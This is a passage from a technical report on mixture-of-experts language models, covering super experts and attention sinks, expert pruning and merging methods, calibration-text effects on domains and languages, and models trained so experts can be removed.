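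The scores in the first three rows are averages over GSM8K and eight multiple-choice tests. Those in the last two rows are averages over five harder tests in mathematics, science and programming, on which the model reasons at length before it answers.

Both controls stay within about half a point of the intact models, so neither the number of experts nor their layers can explain the damage. Mixtral loses 18 points when a single expert fails. Dixit and colleagues also found one expert near the start of Mixtral that mattered for every task, though it may not be the same expert.

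The two Qwen3 rows describe the same model with the same three experts missing. It loses 22% of its average score on the mostly multiple-choice tests and 94% in thinking mode. A multiple-choice test only requires the model to rank the correct short answer above a few others, which a badly damaged model can still do fairly often. When the damaged models had to write out solutions to competition mathematics problems, they repeated themselves in nearly every response until they reached the maximum length.

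Five of DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts are shared experts, and the DeepSeekMoE tests showed that losing a shared expert can do serious damage by itself. Part of the collapse may therefore come from losing these five, whatever the size of their outputs. Su and colleagues matched their controls by number and layer but do not describe one that removes other shared experts. Qwen3 and Mixtral have no shared experts, so this objection does not apply to them.

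### From one expert's output to every later token

Su and colleagues trace the damage to a chain of events that begins with the first token of a text:

1. The router gives the super expert an exceptionally high score for the first token. For other tokens, it spreads its scores more evenly over the experts.
2. A few extreme weights in the super expert's down-projection turn that token's input into an extreme output. In Qwen3, the extreme weights of all three super experts feed the same entry of the residual stream, one of 2,048.
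3. The layer adds this output to the stream, which creates a massive activation. In Qwen3 it grows through layers 1 to 3, and nearly all later layers then carry it along.
4. The next attention step rescales the token's vector. The huge entry dominates the vector's overall size, so everything else in it shrinks. The token therefore has little content to pass on, but its vector still points in a direction that attracts attention from other tokens.
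5. The first token becomes an attention sink, a token that receives a very large share of attention even though it carries little information.

It may seem odd for a model to spend its attention on an uninformative token. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, describe a widely discussed explanation. An attention head gives every available token a score $s_j$, and a softmax converts the scores into weights:

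$$w_j = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_i \exp(s_i)}$$

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. It can put nearly all its weight on the sink. Since the sink passes on very little, the head's output for that token is close to zero.

As an invented example, suppose a head gives the first token, which acts as the sink, a score of 6 and three ordinary tokens a score of 0. The first token gets 99.3% of the weight and the other three share 0.7%. If the sink has a value of 0 and each ordinary token has a value of 1, the head outputs 0.007. Without the super experts, the first token becomes ordinary too, so all four tokens get 25% of the weight each and the head outputs 1, even though nothing in the text is relevant to it.

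In Qwen3, removing the super experts cut the share of attention going to the first token by roughly 90% or more across the layers. Heads that should have added almost nothing then mixed information from unrelated tokens into the residual stream. Only a few early experts were missing and the rest worked correctly, but all later layers received bad input for every token that followed.

Experiments support the first part of this account well. Removing the super expert in one layer eliminated its contribution to the massive activations, and removing all three super experts eliminated both the massive activations and the attention sinks. Removing only the extreme weights also made Qwen3 repeat itself.

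Showing that the loss of the sinks destroys the model's abilities is harder, because the same removal changes the residual stream in other ways. Su and colleagues suggest, for instance, that damaged models can no longer detect where a text should end. Their evidence comes from Llama-3.2-1B, a small dense model, so it only weakly supports a claim about mixture-of-experts models. In Llama-3.2-1B, features linked to the corresponding weights respond strongly to the end-of-text marker. But sinks also typically form at low-content markers, so the features may have more to do with sinks than with endings.

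### Models that survive

A better test is to remove the experts with extreme outputs from a model that does not need a token as its sink. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, did this with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and compared it with Qwen3. Each attention head in gpt-oss has a learned number *b* that enters the softmax without belonging to any token:

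$$w_j = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\exp(b) + \sum_i \exp(s_i)}$$

The weights on the tokens no longer have to add up to 1. With *b* = 6 and four ordinary tokens that each score 0, the tokens together get only 1% of the weight, so the head can output almost nothing without a sink token.

The researchers had each model label online comments, both in its original form and in seven versions adapted to the task through rewritten instructions or learned input vectors. In Qwen3, they found the same three super experts as Su and colleagues. With those experts removed, seven of the eight versions gave no readable answers, and the eighth fell from 0.83 to 0.41 on a score where 1 is perfect. In gpt-oss, two experts had far larger outputs than any in Qwen3, at 43,000 and 52,700. Removing both raised the original model's score from 0.631 to 0.660 and lowered the worst-affected version's score from 0.784 to 0.726.

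This comparison supports the idea that super experts are critical because attention depends on the sinks they create. But it covers one model and a short labelling task, and a test with long mathematical solutions might have revealed more damage in gpt-oss. The two models also differ in many ways besides the learned number.

An expert can produce very large outputs without being indispensable. Some experts in the last layers of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite also produce extreme outputs, but Su and colleagues found that removing them changed perplexity by only 0.01, probably because the activations that later attention steps rely on have already formed in the early layers. Measuring outputs is a quick way to find candidates, but only removal can confirm that an expert is critical.

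Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, independently replicated the finding on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Using different text, they found the same two super experts, with almost the same maximum output for the larger one (1,432 against 1,424). Even with rerouting, masking both experts left accuracy over nine tasks 8.9 points lower than removing two random experts from the same layers. Removing just one of the two super experts lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, while removing half of all the routed experts with a method that spared these two lowered it by 6.0 points.

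Rerouting may still have reduced the damage. Removing the two experts lowered DeepSeek-V2-Lite's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, by 13.3 points in Su and colleagues' experiment and 2.5 in Ali and colleagues'. The experiments differ in other ways, so the removal method may account for only part of this gap.

Ali and colleagues found no super experts in OLMoE or in Moonlight, another open model. OLMoE's residual stream has values about 100 times smaller than DeepSeek-V2-Lite's, so a fixed threshold might have missed them. A scale-adjusted test flagged one expert, but removing it lowered performance by only 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error. In Moonlight, activations grew smoothly through the layers. Moonlight has the same expert layout as DeepSeek-V2-Lite (64 routed experts per layer, six of them active, plus two shared), so the layout alone doesn't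 produce super experts. The two models differ in their router function and training, but nobody has isolated the cause.

Developers have also found ways to train models without massive activations. They mainly want to save memory by storing a model's numbers at low precision, where extreme values cause large rounding errors. The survey by Su and colleagues groups the methods into gates on attention, changes to the softmax, and learned terms like the one in gpt-oss. A gate multiplies a head's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1, so it can turn the head off. According to the paper on super experts, researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team found that such a gate removed the extreme values and improved performance. Softpick instead drops the rule that attention weights must add up to 1. If super experts matter only because models need sinks, these methods should also make models more tolerant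 of losing an expert. This remains a prediction, because the reported results cover extreme values and task performance.

Adapting a model can also change which experts it depends on. In one version of Qwen3 with learned input vectors, Aleksandrov and colleagues found that the largest output of the first super expert dropped from 458 to 0.55, while the third still reached 520. The positions are stable across ordinary text and post-training, but results from testing the original model may not hold for every adapted version.

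### Damage that resembles specialism

Losing the super experts harms some tasks more than others. The table shows Qwen3's scores in its normal mode. The last column is this report's calculation from Su and colleagues' scores, after subtracting the score expected from guessing (50% with two options and 25% with four).

| Test | Intact | Without super experts | Drop | Drop in score above guessing |
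|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-easy (simple science) | 79.5 | 76.1 | 4% | 6% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 79.3 | 72.5 | 9% | 23% |
| WinoGrande (who a word refers to) | 70.6 | 62.1 | 12% | 41% |
| ARC-challenge (harder science) | 52.7 | 46.1 | 12% | 24% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 34.2 | 29.8 | 13% | 48% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 88.7 | 70.7 | 20% | 46% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 77.8 | 56.0 | 28% | 41% |
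| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 59.6 | 39.3 | 34% | 59% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.6 | 42.4 | 53% | 53% |

Removing the super experts lowers raw scores far more in mathematics than in anything else. Much of that difference comes from the test format, because a model is unlikely to get GSM8K answers right by guessing. After correcting for guessing, HellaSwag falls more than GSM8K, and four other tests lose between 41% and 48%. ARC-easy, which tests simple science questions, remains an exception in Qwen3, but even its uncorrected score falls by 30% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 24% in Mixtral.

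A small damage matrix could easily misrepresent this pattern. If a researcher tested only GSM8K, ARC-easy, PIQA and WinoGrande, the mathematics score would fall by 47 points and no other score by more than 8. The three experts would then pass Salomone and colleagues' one-third rule as a well-contained arithmetic group. They would fail the rule if the researcher also tested MMLU, where the score falls by 22 points.

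### What perplexity and random samples miss

DeepSeek-R1 lost nearly all its reasoning ability while its perplexity rose by less than 2. Qwen3's perplexity rose from 8.70 to 59.86, yet its scores in thinking mode fell to about the same low level as DeepSeek-R1's. Perplexity therefore does not reliably rank damaged models by how much ability they have left. The smallest rise was in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where removing one super expert raised perplexity from 9.45 to 9.76 but lowered accuracy by 5.2 points in Ali and colleagues' test.

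Anyone who wants to know whether a model still works after a fault should have it write complete solutions to problems, partly because a damaged model cannot fall into a loop when researchers supply the correct text at every step.

Random sampling has a different weakness. If a model has *N* experts, *K* of them critical, and a researcher tests *n* at random, the chance of missing every critical one is roughly

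$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^{K}$$

For Qwen3, with *N* = 6,144 experts and *K* = 3 super experts, a random sample of 100 experts has a 95% chance of missing all three super experts. A researcher would need to test about 3,900 experts to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Sampling works better for Mixtral, where 100 of the 256 experts would include the single super expert 39% of the time. An operator planning for hardware failures faces the same problem, because the effects of a typical failure are a poor guide to the effects of one that includes a super expert.

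None of the five layers that Engmann and colleagues audited in DeepSeek-V2-Lite contains a super expert. Testing layers 3 and 4 might not have revealed one either, because the audit excluded harm to later tokens, where removing a super expert does most of its damage. The audit's progressive removals used OLMoE, which appears to have no super experts. The results are good evidence about ordinary experts but cannot rule out a few critical ones.

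It is more efficient to record every expert's largest output first, then remove the experts with the most extreme values one at a time and test the effect of each removal. Random removals are still useful as a control because they show how much damage removing an ordinary expert causes.

### Standing committees

Damage could also spread to every subject if a group of experts handled work that all subjects share. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for such groups in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains and calculated each expert's average router weight in each domain. Within a layer, they kept experts that ranked among the top *k* in more than 80% of the domains, where *k* is the number of experts the model runs per token. From these they chose the experts that best combined a high average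 rank with low variation between domains.

In the reported examples, a "standing committee" of two to five experts can dominate a layer. Four of the 64 routed experts in one DeepSeek-V2-Lite layer held 70.5% of the router's weight, and two experts in one OLMoE layer held 29.7%. The top experts for any two domains also overlapped heavily.

Wang and colleagues may have overestimated this overlap because they normally recorded the router's weights only at the last token of each question. If every question ends with the same words, such as a request for an answer, the router may pick the same experts for that last token whatever the subject. The researchers also analysed ordinary web text, which should be less prone to this problem.

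Committee members and super experts seem to be different experts. The committees listed for layer 3 of Qwen3 and of DeepSeek-V2-Lite contain no super expert. Super experts respond most strongly to the first token and may receive little of the router's weight elsewhere, which would explain their absence. Aleksandrov and colleagues found that Qwen3's router sent its super experts between 0.1 and 1.3 times an even share of the tokens. A search for the busiest experts would therefore overlook them, and a pruning method that removes the least-used experts could delete them.

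To test whether committees matter, Wang and colleagues suppressed them in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and rescaled the remaining router weights to add up to 1. The share of correct answers on MMLU fell from 39% to 12% for layer 2, 9% for layer 10 and 3% for layer 26. The share of unanswered questions rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%.

These effects are large, but their cause is unclear. With the layer 26 committee suppressed, the model was right on only about 5% of the questions it answered. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of the responses counted as wrong were probably not real choices between the options. The model may have lost the ability to answer in the required format rather than its knowledge of the subjects. Rescaling could also have caused some of the harm. If a committee held 70% of the weight, rescaling would more than triple the weights of the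 remaining experts, and the developers trained the model without that step.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare the committees with random experts or with other experts that the router uses equally often. The drop in MMLU scores could therefore result from losing any group that receives most of a layer's router weight, whether or not that group serves every subject.

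## Removing many experts at once

Removing a group of experts can expose a function that single removals miss, because the members of the group can no longer make up for one another. *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports the best evidence of containment in a model that was not trained to tolerate removals. When the researchers removed groups of experts from DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 routed experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, the damage stayed largely within one domain.

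### Domain experts in DeepSeek-R1

The experiment ran as follows:

1. Run the model on competition mathematics (AIME 2023), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Main) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench), and add up the router weight that each expert receives.
2. In every layer, list the 128 experts with the highest totals for each domain.
3. Remove the experts that appear on one domain's list and on neither of the others.
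4. Test the model on all three domains.

The results form a small damage matrix. The first row gives the intact model's scores in per cent, and the others give changes in percentage points.

| Experts removed | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Code (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.08 | 70.91 | 63.32 |
| Mathematics only | −9.75 | −1.72 | +1.95 |
| Science only | +2.25 | −11.82 | −2.25 |
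| Code only | +1.59 | +0.81 | −7.64 |

The average on-target change is −9.7 points and the average off-target change is +0.4. (The on-target average uses −7.64 for code, the difference between the reported scores. The paper's printed figure of −6.64 would make the average −9.4.) No off-target loss exceeds a fifth of the on-target loss in its row, so all three groups meet Salomone and colleagues' one-third limit. Salomone and colleagues also require a comparison with random groups of the same size. Dong and colleagues do not report one for this test, or state how many experts each group contained.

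The choice of groups biases the test towards finding containment. An expert that ranked highly for both mathematics and science stayed in place, so the test removed only the experts that mathematics does not share with the other two domains. A real fault would disable shared experts as well. An expert listed only for mathematics might also serve law or French, but the matrix has no columns for these, so it would not show that damage.

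The tests are also small. AIME has 30 problems, so the loss of 9.75 points is about three problems. The damaged models' scores are consistent with five attempts at each problem (67.33% is 101 out of 150), so the gain of 2.25 points is about three extra correct answers out of 150 and may be noise. For science, the GPQA-Main questions used to find the experts include the GPQA-Diamond questions used for testing, which may exaggerate the on-target loss.

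Without its "mathematics experts", DeepSeek-R1 still solved 67% of the AIME problems, keeping 87% of its original score. The removed experts contribute more to mathematics than to the other two subjects, but most of the model's mathematical ability either lies in other parts of the model or can be replaced by them.

### Keeping the right half

The main aim of the paper was to shrink DeepSeek-R1 until it fits on a single server. Dong and colleagues' pruning method, EASY-EP, gives each expert a score and keeps the experts with the highest scores in each layer:

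$$I(E_i) = \sum_{t} g_{i,t}\,\lVert e_{i,t}\rVert\,\bigl(1 - \cos(h_t, \tilde{h}_t)\bigr)$$

For each token *t*, the router weight $g_{i,t}$ times the length of the expert's output $e_{i,t}$ measures how much the expert adds to the layer. The last factor compares the direction of the token's vector before the routed experts ($h_t$) and after them ($\tilde{h}_t$). If the experts together barely change that direction, the cosine between the two vectors is close to 1 and the token gets little weight.

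Suppose expert A has a weight of 0.4 and an output of length 2 on a token where the cosine is 0.99. Its score is 0.4 × 2 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.008. Expert B has a weight of 0.1 and an output of length 5, and the cosine is 0.70, so its score is 0.1 × 5 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.15. Expert B's score is almost 19 times as high, even though its router weight is a quarter of expert A's.

The calibration set, the text used to calculate the scores, contained just 25 problems per domain and the model's own answers. The table shows DeepSeek-R1's average score on eight tests with half of its experts removed.

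| Experts kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 67.2 |
| Random half | 17.4 |
| Half that the router picks most often | 31.6 |
| Half with the highest total router weight | 56.5 |
| EASY-EP, a separate half for each domain | 66.6 |
| EASY-EP, one half for all domains | 61.5 |

The figure of 66.6 combines several pruned models, each tested only on the domain it was pruned for. A single model pruned for all domains averages 61.5. More than half of its drop in score comes from one test, on Chinese finance exams, where it falls from 82.1% to 58.0%.

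Super experts may explain part of the collapse after random pruning. Five of the ten that Su and colleagues found in DeepSeek-R1 are routed experts, and keeping a random half of the routed experts would preserve all five only about 3% of the time. EASY-EP would tend to keep them, because they produce very large outputs and change the first token's vector drastically. Dong and colleagues do not test this explanation. Su and colleagues removed all ten together, so the effect of losing only a few is unknown.

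Dong and colleagues repeated the removal test using EASY-EP scores instead of router weights to identify domain experts. Removing the science group still lowered science performance by 12.7 points, but removing the mathematics group lowered mathematics by only 4.4 points, and removing the code group lowered code by 1.1. They suggest that the lists overlapped more under this score, which left fewer experts to remove. The evidence for separate code experts therefore depends heavily on how those experts are identified.

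A further test measures how a pruned model performs in domains it was not meant to serve. The changes are in percentage points relative to the intact model.

| Half kept for | Mathematics | Code | Science | Medicine | Finance | Computer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +2.1 | −17.2 | −24.0 | −46.2 | −23.9 | −37.0 |
| Code | −39.1 | −2.2 | −31.0 | −50.9 | −29.1 | −24.5 |
| Science | −12.4 | −9.7 | −0.8 | −16.8 | −24.6 | −36.3 |

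The model can still do mathematics without half of the experts in every layer, as long as the right half is removed, which is evidence that the experts specialize. But removing that half harms the other five functions in the table, some of them severely.

### The selection problem

A pruned model that still works might seem to show that its experts are independent parts. It is weak evidence, because pruning methods search for the removals that do the least harm. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OMP-MoE*, state the goal as an equation:

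$$\min_{E:\,|E|=n}\ \Bigl\lVert Y - \sum_{e \in E} V_e \Bigr\rVert^2$$

Here *Y* is the layer's full output on the calibration text, $V_e$ is the weighted contribution of expert *e*, and *E* is the set of *n* experts to keep. The method adds experts to *E* one at a time, always choosing the one that brings the sum of the kept experts' contributions closest to *Y*. In *MoNE*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) likewise define pruning as the search for the set whose removal changes the layer's output least, whereas a hardware failure removes experts regardless of how much the output changes.

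The best way to remove many experts can do far less damage than a typical one. In an idealised layer of 256 experts, made up of 128 pairs of perfect duplicates, a good pruning method could remove one expert from each pair without any loss. But there are more than 10⁷⁵ ways to remove half of the experts, and only about one in 10³⁷ of them takes exactly one from each pair. A random removal of half the experts would, on average, eliminate both members of 32 pairs and with them a quarter of the layer's functions. Even a layer that kept one expert from each pair would have no duplicates left, so any later fault would destroy a function.

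Successful pruning shows redundancy, though not fault containment. Zhang and colleagues replaced pruned experts with "novices", fixed vectors equal to each expert's average output. Replacing a quarter of the experts in Qwen2-57B-A14B this way lowered the average score on nine mostly multiple-choice tests by only 0.14 points. Those experts evidently added little that depended on the input, at least on these tests.

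Zhang and colleagues also report that the busiest experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite were the same for three different tasks, whereas in DeepSeek-R1 the 16 highest-ranked experts in each layer mostly differed between mathematics, science and code. The models differ in size and number of experts per layer (64 versus 256), and the tasks differ too, so both findings may be correct.

Pruning is more informative when it fails than when it succeeds. If a model loses an ability even though the pruning method was designed to avoid damage, that ability depended on the removed experts.

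### Pruning, merging and the choice of test

Developers can also shrink a model by merging experts, which means averaging the weights of several experts into one. In tests that ask a model to choose among given answers, merging had looked better than pruning. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, compared the two on tasks where the model has to write its answer as well. Their pruning method, REAP, scores an expert by its average contribution over the tokens that reach it:

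$$R(E_i) = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t \in T_i} g_{i,t}\,\lVert e_{i,t}\rVert$$

The set $T_i$ contains the $n_i$ tokens for which the router picks expert *i*. The weight $g_{i,t}$ and the output $e_{i,t}$ are defined as in EASY-EP. EASY-EP uses a sum, which favours frequently used experts, but REAP uses an average, which can preserve an expert that is rarely used but contributes a lot when it is. For example, REAP ranks an expert that contributes 3 units on each of 10 tokens above one that contributes 0.1 units on each of 1,000, although their totals are 30 and 100.

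The table shows scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B after it lost half of its experts. HC-SMoE and M-SMoE are merging methods.

| Task | Intact | REAP pruning | HC-SMoE merging | M-SMoE merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 58.1 | 55.7 | 37.9 | 41.3 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 | 87.5 | 72.8 | 83.1 |
| Creative writing | 81.1 | 71.8 | 0.8 | 72.5 |
| Multiple choice | 72.1 | 51.8 | 54.2 | 45.1 |

HC-SMoE, which merges experts, appears to be the best method on multiple-choice tests, but its model can barely produce usable creative writing. Lasby and colleagues explain the difference by noting that after a merge, the router can no longer vary the mix of the original experts for each token. Suppose two experts output 10 and 0, and the router mixes them 90 to 10 for one token and 10 to 90 for another. The layer should produce 9 and then 1, but a merged expert that outputs the average gives 5 both times.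 After pruning, the router can still weight each remaining expert separately.

Removing super experts hurt written mathematics more than multiple choice, whereas in the REAP column multiple choice falls by 20 points and mathematics by about one. The multiple-choice results used computer code as calibration text, but switching to general web text raised those scores only slightly. Knowledge of many subjects may depend on more experts than a heavily trained skill like mathematics does, which would make it harder to preserve with half the experts removed.

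Kimi-K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, got worse on a narrower range of tasks when half of its experts were pruned with REAP. Its average on short coding problems fell from 65.9% to 64.6%, and its score on repairing real software rose slightly. But its score on tasks that require several rounds of calls to outside tools fell from 35.5% to 16.4%, even though the calibration text included examples of tool calls. An average over all tasks would make the loss look mild.

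In Qwen3-Coder-480B, removing the half of the experts that the router picked least often cut the average coding score from 66.0% to 1.1%, while removing half with REAP left it at 64.4%.

### Abilities missing from the calibration text

Pruning can only preserve abilities that the model uses on the calibration text. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on C4, a large collection of English web pages, the pruned models' ability to write code collapsed, and several solved no coding problems. When Dong and colleagues calibrated on ordinary web text, DeepSeek-R1 scored zero in both mathematics and code, whereas keeping a random half of its experts had given scores of 8% and 21%. Calibrating on web text was therefore worse for these tasks than choosing experts at random, probably because it leads the method to remove the experts used for them, while random choice keeps about half of those experts.

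Pruning can affect coding tests differently, depending on the calibration data. In *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Benazir, Chen and colleagues (2026) pruned Qwen3.6 with REAP and tested it on two sets of short programming problems. On HumanEval, the model scored 28% after calibration on C4 and 71% after calibration on a mixture that included code, but on MBPP, C4 gave the better result. A loss on one coding test is therefore not enough to show that a model has lost "its code experts".

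*Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes a more gradual pattern. The study used a general instruction corpus to choose which experts to prune, and multi-step calculations deteriorated first. The experts involved in those calculations ranked in the middle because the corpus used them only a little, so only deeper pruning removed them.

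A pruned model can lose its ability in a subject even when the calibration text includes that subject. Zhou and colleagues pruned half of the neurons inside Qwen3's experts, using text from eleven domains that included code, and the model's score on the MBPP coding benchmark fell to 4%. The score was 66.8% when they used only the five domains in which the model writes free text. Their method added up each neuron's importance over all the domains, so neurons that mattered for code could be removed to keep neurons that mattered for other subjects.

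Such losses may not show up in standard metrics. In *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), a Qwen3.6 model pruned by 75% appeared to invent fewer facts in its biomedical summaries than one pruned by 50%, with a relative rate of 0.204 against 0.507. But its summaries averaged 97 words, compared with 205 for the unpruned model, which left less room for errors. Two common measures of similarity to a reference summary barely changed.

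The choice of calibration text matters less if developers train the model afterwards. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) turns the selected experts into a single dense network and trains it to imitate the original. In that study, changing the subject of the calibration text replaced roughly a quarter of the selected experts but moved final accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.6 points. Retraining probably repaired much of the difference, but a running system that has just lost its experts cannot retrain.

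### Languages

Languages are a natural place to look for containment, because a text's language is usually clear and researchers can ask the same question in each one. In an early example from 2023, recounted by Lasby and colleagues, Koishekenov and colleagues found that they could prune up to 80% of a translation model's experts without further training. This can save a lot of memory for an operator who needs only a few languages. Like other pruning results, it shows that the chosen function can survive, but provides less evidence about what happens to the model's other functions.

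Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, pruned four models with REAP and tested them on the same 900 reading-comprehension questions in English and Lithuanian. When they removed a quarter of the experts using English calibration text, the median loss in accuracy was 1.7 points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell by 1.0 point to 93.3% in English, but from 89.9% to 22.3% in Lithuanian, no better than guessing among four options.

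The damage in Lithuanian affected writing as well as reading. Models failed to stop writing, switched to English, invented word forms and garbled accented letters. An operator who tested only in English would have noticed almost no damage.

English survived because the method protected it, which makes the damage matrix look like that of a well-contained fault, with a large loss in Lithuanian and almost none in English. The small number of experts that made the difference is more informative. English and Lithuanian calibration kept 90% to 94% of the same experts, so in a layer that keeps 96 out of 128, the two sets would differ by only six to ten. Rasymas and Kvedaras trace the problem mainly to the last layers, where 55% to 72% of expert selections for Lithuanian text go to just eight experts, compared with 19% to 39% for English. English calibration removes some of the eight used most for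 Lithuanian.

Lithuanian calibration, by contrast, removed most of the Lithuanian loss and never significantly harmed English comprehension, although predictions of English text became slightly worse. English may have more spare experts, or Lithuanian text may use most of the experts that English needs. Separate modules for the two languages would have produced a more symmetrical result. Containment also weakened as more experts were pruned. With half of the experts gone, Gemma 4 answered at chance level in Lithuanian whatever the calibration text, and in English with four of the six calibration sets.

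Chen and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Rasymas and Kvedaras, ran a more direct test by masking the experts in Qwen3-30B that were used for only one language. Masking them in early or late layers mainly harmed performance in that language, while masking them in the middle layers had hardly any effect. This test tried to disable a function instead of preserving one, so the selection problem does not apply in the same way. But as with DeepSeek-R1, the researchers chose experts that were exclusive to one group, and the faults of such experts are the most likely to stay contained.

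Other work found little dependence on language. Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, pruned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and tested it in seven languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Russian. English calibration text worked about as well as text in the target language under moderate pruning, but fell behind when few experts remained. The researchers could remove about half of the experts before performance dropped below the original model's, and the pattern was similar in every subject area they tested.

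These results may differ because of the amount of training text in each language. All seven languages are common on the web, while Lithuanian makes up 0.17% of a recent web archive, compared with 42.6% for English. A model may use experts shared by many languages for a common language, and a few specialised experts for a rarer one. The two studies also used different models and pruning methods, so this explanation needs to be tested on both kinds of language in one model.

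### Domains at the level of neurons

Individual neurons may be a better place to look for specialization than whole experts. Each expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, each of which adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the expert's output. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of these additions, taking the router's weight into account, and compared the top 6.25% across samples of text. These top neurons overlapped by 58% to 74% for two samples from the same domain, and by 15% to 24% for samples from different domains. Random sets of the same size would overlap by about 6%.

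As in the OLMoE example, a minority of mixed experts held most of each set. When a domain's set was the top 1% of neurons, a tenth of the experts in a layer held between 53% and 84% of it across the six models.

To test whether the models need these neurons, Zhou and colleagues set the top 10% for one domain to zero in every layer. Removing the code set reduced scores on HumanEval and MBPP to at most 0.40% in all six models. Removing either of two mathematics sets reduced GSM8K scores to at most 1.06%. Removing a random 10% of the neurons lowered scores by no more than 15.86 points on any test, so the collapse was due to the choice of neurons rather than the number removed.

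These on-target losses are much larger than those in DeepSeek-R1, but they do not demonstrate containment, because Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on tasks that matched the removed set. They reported how removing code neurons affects code but not how it affects mathematics or Chinese, so their results fill only the diagonal of a damage matrix. Removing a set that every task depends on would give the same result as removing a set that only code depends on.

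Off-target damage is likely because the sets include neurons that rank highly for several domains, whereas Dong and colleagues left shared experts in place. In Qwen3, each set probably also includes neurons from the super experts, since neurons with very large outputs rank highly and those experts produce such outputs on every kind of text. The Chinese results are consistent with this. Removing the neurons for free writing in Chinese cut Qwen3's score on a Chinese multiple-choice exam from 83.4% to 29.7%, close to guessing, while the newer Qwen3.5 fell only from 84.4% to 76.8%. Qwen3 may therefore have lost something more basic than Chinese. Super experts cannot explain all the results, however, because OLMoE appears to have none and its code scores also fell to zero.

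A damaged model can seem to improve. Qwen1.5-MoE scored 14.6% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", and 46.4% after it lost a set of medical neurons. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, while the damaged model mostly answered "yes" or "no", which are correct more often.

Pruning by neuron also preserved some abilities better than pruning by expert. With a quarter of its capacity removed, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 69.4% on MMLU using Zhou and colleagues' method and 61.6% using REAP, while its code scores under the two methods were within 1.2 points of each other. Neuron pruning can remove the unimportant parts of an expert and keep the rest, whereas a failed accelerator removes whole experts, including neurons that other domains need.

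## Models trained so that experts can be removed

Standard training does nothing to keep subjects in separate experts, so most experts end up serving several. Researchers have tried to train models that keep them separate. DEMix (2021) assigns each document to an expert by its source. EMO, released in May 2026, makes all the tokens of a document share a limited pool of experts. REX, from October 2026, starts with a finished model and concentrates one field of knowledge in newly added experts. Each design makes some functions much easier to isolate. Only the work on REX directly measures how removing experts affects other abilities, and it found large losses in neighbouring subjects.

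### One expert for each source

Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMIX Layers*, trained language models on text from eight sources, including court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. Every feed-forward layer has eight experts, one per source. During training a label takes the place of the router:

$$g_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j = d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

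Here *d* is the document's source and $g_j$ is the weight of expert *j*. A court opinion therefore trains only the legal expert and the parts of the model that all documents share.

Text from users has no source label, so the trained model can also mix its experts, weighting each by the estimated probability that the text comes from that expert's source. An expert that has predicted the text well so far gets more weight.

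Gururangan and colleagues tested removal by disabling one expert at a time in their smallest model, which uses 125 million parameters per token. They compared the result with a model they had trained from scratch with old books in place of the disabled expert's source. The table shows perplexity on the affected source for five of the eight experts, and the average over all eight.

| Source | Intact | Expert removed | Never trained on the source |
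|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, removing the expert undoes about 83% of the benefit of training on the source. Gururangan and colleagues infer that most of what a model learns about a source ends up in that source's expert.

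They do not report how each removal affected the other seven sources, but their other results give a good indication. If a label chooses the expert, a medical paper never passes through the legal expert, so removing the legal expert cannot affect perplexity on that paper. If the model mixes experts, removing one may raise perplexity on other sources. In a model of the same size, average perplexity was 17.8 with all eight experts mixed and 18.4 when each text used only its own expert. Removing all seven other experts therefore raises perplexity by 0.6, so removing one of them should usually raise it by less. By comparison, removing a text's own expert raises it by about 10.

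Removing the web expert is more likely to cause damage beyond web text. The model relied mainly on this expert for computer code and commercial contracts, which were not among the training sources. Removing it would probably harm performance on both, although the expert labels don't show this dependence.

### A shared pool for each document

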